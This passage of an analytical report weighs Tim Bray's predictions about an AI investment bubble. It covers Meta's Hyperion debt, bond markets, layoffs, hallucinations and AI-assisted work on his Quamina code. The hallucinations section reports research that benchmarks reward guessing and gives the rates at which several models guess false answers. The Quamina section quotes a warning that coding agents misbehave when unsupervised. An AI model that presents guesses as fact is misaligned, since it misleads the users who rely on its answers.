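The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet because of two accounting judgments. First, Meta has to add the venture's debts to its own only if it controls the venture and bears enough of its gains or losses, and Meta says it doesn't meet both conditions. Second, as a tenant, Meta has to record only the rent for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, and a four-year lease keeps that amount small.

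Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision not to consolidate but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning that it required especially difficult judgment. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) called this "a bright red flag" and had argued earlier that Meta's accounting treatment fits badly with the risk investors believe they are taking.

Bray is right that the arrangement is effectively debt, but it has not misled bond investors. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that managers such as Pimco regard Beignet as a Meta subsidiary, and that some buyers of its bonds sold Meta's ordinary bonds to avoid holding too much of the company's debt.

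Bray overstates two points, at least for Hyperion. He wrote that technology companies promise to pay whether or not the data centers ever operate, but according to Meta's announcement, its leases start when construction is complete and the guarantee has limits. He also treats fragile GPUs and hidden debt as parts of one problem. Meta's announced $27 billion budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and does not mention chips. If Hyperion's GPUs burn out, the direct loss should fall on whoever bought them.

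Other loans are secured by chips. In late November, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave* that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, was preparing to borrow about $4.5 billion against its chips and a contract with Meta. Under such contracts, Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power. If CoreWeave failed to deliver, its lenders could be left with used GPUs, and the rents discussed above would matter a great deal to them.

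### Who would take the losses

Bray thinks AI profits won't cover these debts. He wrote that either the payments will take "a meat-axe to Big Tech profits" or the lenders will go unpaid. If the lenders go unpaid, he suggested, taxpayers, pension funds and insurance companies would cover the losses.

For Hyperion, Meta's shareholders would probably take most of the loss, either through years of rent on a campus the company didn't need or through the guarantee. Blue Owl's investors would come next, followed by the bondholders. Fortune (2025) reported that Pimco bought some of the bonds and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them. Both firms invest largely for pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers. Many of the same people own Meta shares through index funds, so pension savers would lose something whether the loss fell on shareholders or bondholders.

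Bray detected "a distinct odor of 2008". Before that crisis, banks also kept large investments in separate companies, and many had to absorb the losses when those companies got into trouble. But the banks' companies bought long-term mortgage securities with loans that lasted only weeks or months. When lenders refused to renew the loans, the companies had to sell the securities in a falling market or turn to banks that had little capital to spare. The owner of a data center bond that matures in the 2040s can sell it at a loss but normally can't demand early repayment, so a panic among bondholders would not by itself force Meta to sell anything.

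The stronger resemblance to 2008 is that many borrowers could fail together. Before that crash, rating agencies badly underestimated how many mortgages would default at once if house prices fell nationwide. Data center debt depends on a few tenants who all need demand for AI to keep growing. Guarantees between AI companies add to the risk. In July 2026, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion to help finance a data center for OpenAI in Ohio. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would probably owe the money just as its own chip sales were collapsing. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 after making similar promises about mortgage securities.

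Taxpayers would be most likely to pay if the losses reached banks or insurers whose failure would spread to other institutions. Governments have much less reason to rescue a technology company's bondholders, who could lose money without disrupting anyone else's bank account or pension payment.

The share of the boom financed by debt therefore matters more than any one company's balance sheet. In December 2025, *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse* predicted that if shareholders and venture investors supplied most of the money, the crash would resemble that of 2000 and leave cheap machine learning for everyone. That condition has become less secure. Bank of America counted $270 billion of new bonds from AI-related companies in 2026 by early July, nearly twice the total for all of 2025.

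### How the debt has fared in 2026

Lenders have kept lending but now charge more. In July, a BlackRock-linked company called Sopaipilla Investor borrowed $12.55 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas, using almost the same structure as Hyperion. Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (2026) reported that the sellers first suggested an interest rate 2.875 percentage points above US government bonds. They settled on about 2.75 points, for a yield of around 7.5%. The yield on Hyperion's bonds was about half a point lower that day.

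Half a point on $12.55 billion is about $63 million a year, which Meta can easily afford. The bonds also got high credit ratings, A+ from S&P and AA− from Fitch, largely because of Meta's guarantee. The higher rate suggests that investors already own a lot of this debt and want a better return for buying more, but they are still willing to lend.

Investors can quickly lose or regain confidence in a company that borrows for AI, as happened with Oracle. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a three-year high in November 2025 because investors were worried about how much it was borrowing for AI, according to DSHR's Blog's *Mind The GAAP* (2025). *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand*, from the asset manager TwentyFour, reports that a later Oracle bond sale drew record orders of about $129 billion. Even then, Oracle had to pay about half a percentage point more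 than a typical company in the lowest band of investment-grade ratings.

Riskier companies have borrowed heavily too. In the first four months of 2026, US AI projects sold $26.6 billion of high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower is more likely to default. That was more than double the total for all of 2025, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*. Such borrowers have recently met resistance. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to get its financing. Unlike Meta, these companies have no huge advertising business to pay their debts if AI disappoints, so their lenders are much more exposed to the kind of loss Bray fears.

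## His predictions and how they have fared

Bray has one well-known forecasting failure, which he brought up himself. Around 2010, when the first self-driving prototypes appeared, he publicly predicted that the technology would soon be everywhere and would "turn the economy inside out". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they haven't transformed the economy. In 2024 Bray still thought self-driving cars would succeed eventually. He was wrong mostly about timing, and his AI forecasts have also done worst on timing.

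Those forecasts come mainly from "Money Bubble" (February 2024), "GenAI Predictions" (the second half of 2025), "After the Bubble" (December 2025) and the posts about Quamina. This report paraphrases a machine-written summary of "GenAI Predictions", so Bray's wording may differ.

### A crash by 2026

"Money Bubble" opens with Bray predicting that he would probably lose "quite a lot of money in the next year or two". He published it on 25 February 2024, so that period ended in February 2026. He blamed AI for only part of the danger, so any large and lasting fall in share prices would have counted in his favor.

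The fall Bray predicted did not come. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by roughly a third, from about 5,090 when he wrote to about 6,850 at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's share price more than doubled. He came closest to being right in April 2025, when new US tariffs frightened investors and the index dropped almost 19% from its February peak, to about 2% below its level when he published. It had set a new record by the end of June.

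A comment by a reader, Max Pool, under the 2024 post helps to explain the miss. Pool cited Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who had just calculated that Nvidia was about 56% overvalued. Damodaran assumed that Nvidia's revenue would grow by 32% a year for five years, which would have taken it from $60.9 billion to about $80 billion in the following financial year. Nvidia took in $130.5 billion. Much of the rise in its share price therefore came from sales beyond even a generous forecast. But Nvidia's sales are other companies' spending on AI, so they can't show whether that spending will pay off.

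Software shares did crash in the last month of Bray's two-year window. Evans described the selling spreading to other industries, most recently real estate services, as investors tried to guess where people would panic about AI next. Bray had expected disappointment with AI to be the trigger, but these investors were afraid that AI would work too well.

In "GenAI Predictions" he forecast that the spending would stop, probably by 2026. This was badly wrong. The hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 is around $725 billion. Share prices fell in early November, but investors paid $81 billion for new shares in Anthropic that same month. Even a collapse in late December would come after most of the year's money had been spent.

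Share prices rise in every bubble until it ends, so high prices don't disprove one. Some of the profits that support today's prices also depend on the boom. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an analysis of the first quarter of 2026, when Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their normal operations. Much of this income was paper gains on investments that are hard to sell. The income raised total S&P 500 earnings by about 12%, and without it, earnings growth would have been close to its five-year average of 16%. The accounting rule that counts such gains as income would also count a fall in the investments' value as a loss.

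By December 2025 Bray had stopped giving a date. *After the Bubble* says only that "there will be a crash and a hangover", and a single calm year can't disprove that. But an investor needs to know when the crash will come. Someone who sold an S&P 500 fund when "Money Bubble" appeared would have needed the index to fall by about a quarter from its end-of-2025 level to buy back in at the same price.

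### How bad the crash would be

Bray has changed his mind more than once about how much damage a crash would do. In 2024 he wrote that a crash as bad as 2008 "wouldn't surprise" him, and he was betting that it would take down much of the financial world. In "GenAI Predictions" he expected the losses to fall mainly on investors. A few months later, in "After the Bubble", he compared the situation to 2008 again, and in February 2026 he referred in passing to the "systemic damage" that everyone would have to recover from.

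The borrowing probably explains the second change. Meta announced the Hyperion deal in October 2025, and about half of the December post is about debts of that kind. Borrowing makes a crash more dangerous because unpaid debts can bring down lenders as well as hurt shareholders. Bray was right to become more worried as the borrowing grew, although he did not explain why he had been less worried a few months before.

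Some much more cautious people now share part of his concern. West Coast Stat Views' *As previously mentioned, sometimes it's less about the facts* (2026) quotes the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. In it, the bank warned that the AI investment boom "raises questions about the sustainability" of current conditions. The post describes the central bankers as sounding "just a bit panicked" and points out that critics such as Ed Zitron had been making the same argument for longer and in more detail.

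Nobody can judge these forecasts before a crash. If one comes, the test should be whether it hurts borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. Bray's comparison with 2008 will have been right if banks fail or ordinary businesses, such as bakeries, can't renew their loans. If technology shares and data center bonds lose half their value while ordinary lending continues, his milder forecast from 2025 will have been the better one.

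### Hallucinations

Bray also predicted that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, would not be eliminated. The prediction builds on his 2024 argument that language models lack "meaning". He recommended a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In its thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus, which has never come across a bear or a stick, has nothing useful to say.

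Bray did not agree with everything in the paper, but he quoted its conclusion that "meaning cannot be learned from form alone". On this view, a model has no knowledge of the world to check a sentence against, so it can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. He accepted that engineers might one day add databases of facts and perhaps other abilities.

Another explanation attributes much of the problem to the way developers test models. Hackaday's *Your LLM Won't Stop Lying Any Time Soon* (2025) describes a paper in which researchers argued that popular benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so it always scores better if it guesses. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average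 (0.2 minus 0.8), and the model scores better by answering "I don't know". The researchers proposed changing the benchmarks.

Recent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis fit this second explanation rather well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026).

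These rates are shares of only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 false answers among the other 40, and a rate of 4% means one or two. The models ran at different effort settings, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap that wide suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

Bray's forecast has been right so far, but it was a safe one, because a single invented fact is enough to keep it true. The commercial consequences have been smaller than he expected in 2024. Two of the models that guess most often come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined annualized revenue is more than $100 billion.

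### Layoffs and reverse centaurs

Bray predicted that there would be no mass layoffs. If models keep making things up, somebody has to check their work, which is a good reason to doubt that they will replace office workers in huge numbers. Bray knew that investors were hoping for mass layoffs. In a speech that Willison (2025) quoted, Cory Doctorow described their hope as the boss firing you, keeping half of your salary and giving the other half to the AI company. Doctorow said this was the story behind Morgan Stanley's forecast of $13 trillion in growth.

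Doctorow calls a person helped by a machine a "centaur" and a person who cleans up after one a "reverse centaur". A radiologist who asks software for a second opinion is a centaur. If the hospital fires most of its radiologists and has the rest approve the software's readings at high speed, those who remain become reverse centaurs. Gustafson, in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, calls this arrangement "a liability dump" because the person takes the blame for mistakes they had no time to catch.

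The layoff figures for 2025 support Bray. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts in the United States, counted about 1.2 million that year. Employers attributed about 55,000 of them to AI, which is under 5% of the total and far fewer than the tens of millions of jobs that Bray thought investors had in mind. Their explanations are not very reliable, since a company may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

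But employers can also shrink their staff by not hiring, which layoff counts don't include, so Bray's forecast could prove literally true even if new graduates struggle to find work. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Some young people may also be avoiding these careers. In February 2026 Bray quoted someone on Mastodon whose office had seen "a huge drop" in applications from computer science students for work placements, which the person attributed to a belief that programming had no future.

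All of these figures predate the coding agents of late 2026, so it is too early to say whether the forecast will hold. The evidence for reverse centaurs is less formal. Bray pointed to several accounts of overwork and burnout among programmers who use AI heavily. In one of them, Siddhant Khare argued that AI reduces the work of producing code but adds to the work of coordinating, reviewing and deciding, which falls on people.

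### Claude's work on Quamina

Bray expected AI coding tools to last, but he thought they would be weak at low-level code, which manages memory and other machine resources directly, and at concurrent code, in which several threads (tasks running at the same time) share data. Concurrent code is hard to get right because a mistake may show up only when two threads happen to use the same data at the same moment.

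His own project, Quamina, is a fair test of this because it has to match events against patterns very fast, without allocating new memory for each event. In *Quamina + Claude, Case 1*, Bray (2026) explains that Rob Sayre's first Claude-written changes used standard tricks, such as clearing a list and reusing it instead of building a new one each time. Sayre asked Claude to profile the program, got "good and bad ideas" back, and picked the good ones.

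Two improvements then surprised Bray. Quamina represents its patterns as a finite automaton, a network of states in which each character of the input moves the program from one state to the next. The program can make some moves without reading a character, and the states it can reach from a given state by such moves alone are called that state's epsilon closure. Bray's code calculated each closure when it was first needed, and every thread kept its own copy. Sayre and Claude pointed out that a closure depends only on the network, not the input, so Quamina could calculate it once, when the user adds a pattern, and let all the threads share it. Bray called this "not bad, and not trivial."

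The second improvement changed how the code keeps track of the states it has visited. Without such a record, a program that follows free moves may loop forever. Bray's code kept a list of visited states for each search. Sayre and Claude replaced the list by giving each search a number and marking every state it reached with that number, so the search could skip any state it had already marked. Benchmarks confirmed that the change worked.

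Both changes are low-level work, and the first also involves data shared between threads. Other projects had similar results in 2026. Buf's *connect-rust joins the Connect project* describes two libraries in Rust, a language designed for low-level programming, that let programs exchange data over a network. Claude did most of the work in about six weeks, directed by an Anthropic engineer. Willison (2026) reported that the developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, had used coding agents to move a critical part of it to Rust. An expert was in charge in each case. Bray (2026), in *Quamina + Claude, Case 2*, quotes a warning from Rishi Baldawa, who directed Quamina's translation into Rust, that agents "need to be told what to care about" and misbehave when unsupervised.

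Bray's happy ending lasted about six months, until September 2026, when he announced in *Un Racing* (Bray, 2026) that he would no longer accept changes written by Claude if he could detect them. The post replaces those from February as his latest known statement on AI. Most of his reasons were moral: environmental damage, the use of other people's intellectual property, the enrichment of people he fears, and the unhappiness of people he respects. He conceded that Claude and its competitors write "perfectly decent code" and that refusing it would have a real downside. He did not say whether he still believed his February argument that there were too few programmers for the environmental objection to matter much.

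He also had a technical reason. He no longer understood or trusted about 500 lines of Quamina's code and tests, the part that computes epsilon closures. He had admired this work in February. He had reviewed every step, asked for changes in most of them, and found each one reasonable. "But in the big picture my reviewing was ineffective," he wrote, and he wondered how typical that was.

Bray made one exception, for reports of security problems. Someone had used Claude to scan Quamina, and it found 14 problems. The ugliest was a data race, in which one thread changes data while another is using it. Bray fixed the race himself, but his test then ran so slowly that he spent a long time looking for a second fault in the wrong place. The test itself was causing the slowdown. Its reading thread ran about twenty times as fast as its updating thread and finished almost at once, and the updates that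 continued alone produced hugely complicated automata.

During the search, Bray rewrote another component so that threads would pass messages to each other instead of sharing data. The next day a reader, Ed Davies, noticed that two threads requesting a count at the same moment could receive each other's answers. Bray agreed but said the bug was harmless there because the counts only had to be roughly right. Claude had found an existing concurrency bug, and Bray, who had 47 years of programming experience, had added a new one while fixing it. This suggests that he was comparing AI with a rather high human standard. It doesn't settle how well AI writes concurrent software, because finding such bugs is easier than avoiding them in new code.

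### Review as the bottleneck

In February 2026 Bray predicted, almost in passing, that writing code faster would only move the delay to code review. This may be his most useful prediction about programming.

If a change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review, AI that makes the writing ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 2.8, which makes the work about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the work would be only five times as fast. This is one reason to doubt claims of tenfold productivity, as Bray does. He also said that every attempt to measure the gains had found none, though he admitted that the studies dated from 2024 and might be out of date.

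Open-source projects had the problem early. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, noted that the popular project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. He compared adding capacity to building a bigger bathtub, which will still overflow if the tap stays on. Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, complained in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* of a growing number of worthless AI-written submissions. GitHub, which hosts most of this work, has added a setting that lets projects turn off outside contributions of this kind.

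Companies have run into this problem too. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani compares four sets of data and finds that the delay has moved to checking code, and that about four times as much code yields only a tenth more value. He cautions that the need for review varies greatly with the damage a faulty change could do.

AI can also review code. According to Osmani, GitHub's Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in over a fifth of all reviews on the site. These reviews may catch many bugs, but they would not have solved Bray's problem, that he no longer understood his own program. Ronacher wrote that more and more people were telling him they had the same problem. In August 2026 Willison quoted a sketch by the programmer Florian Herrengt in which a team can't fix a recurring bug. The person who built the feature doesn't know where the data comes from when asked,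 and offers to ask Claude.

Bray's other February forecast was that coding tools would never make anyone very rich. It has already proved wrong about the size of the market, but it is still unclear whether the tools will earn large profits.

| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars will soon be everywhere | About 2010 | Wrong on timing |
| Large investment losses within a year or two | February 2024 | Wrong for the market as a whole |
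| Advertising will not pay for generative AI | February 2024 | Right so far |
| A crash could be as bad as 2008 | February 2024, December 2025 | Too early to say |
| Losses will fall mainly on investors | Second half of 2025 | Too early to say |
| AI spending will stop, probably by 2026 | Second half of 2025 | Wrong |
| Hallucinations will not be eliminated | Second half of 2025 | Right so far |
| No mass layoffs | Second half of 2025 | Right for 2025, too early to say beyond that |
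| AI coding tools will last | Second half of 2025 | Right so far |
| AI will be weak at low-level code | Second half of 2025 | Mostly wrong, given expert direction |
| AI will be weak at concurrent code | Second half of 2025 | Too early to say |
| There will be a crash (no date given) | December 2025 | Too early to say |
| Review will become the bottleneck in programming | February 2026 | Right so far |
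| Coding tools will not make anyone very rich | February 2026 | Wrong on market size, too early to say on profit |
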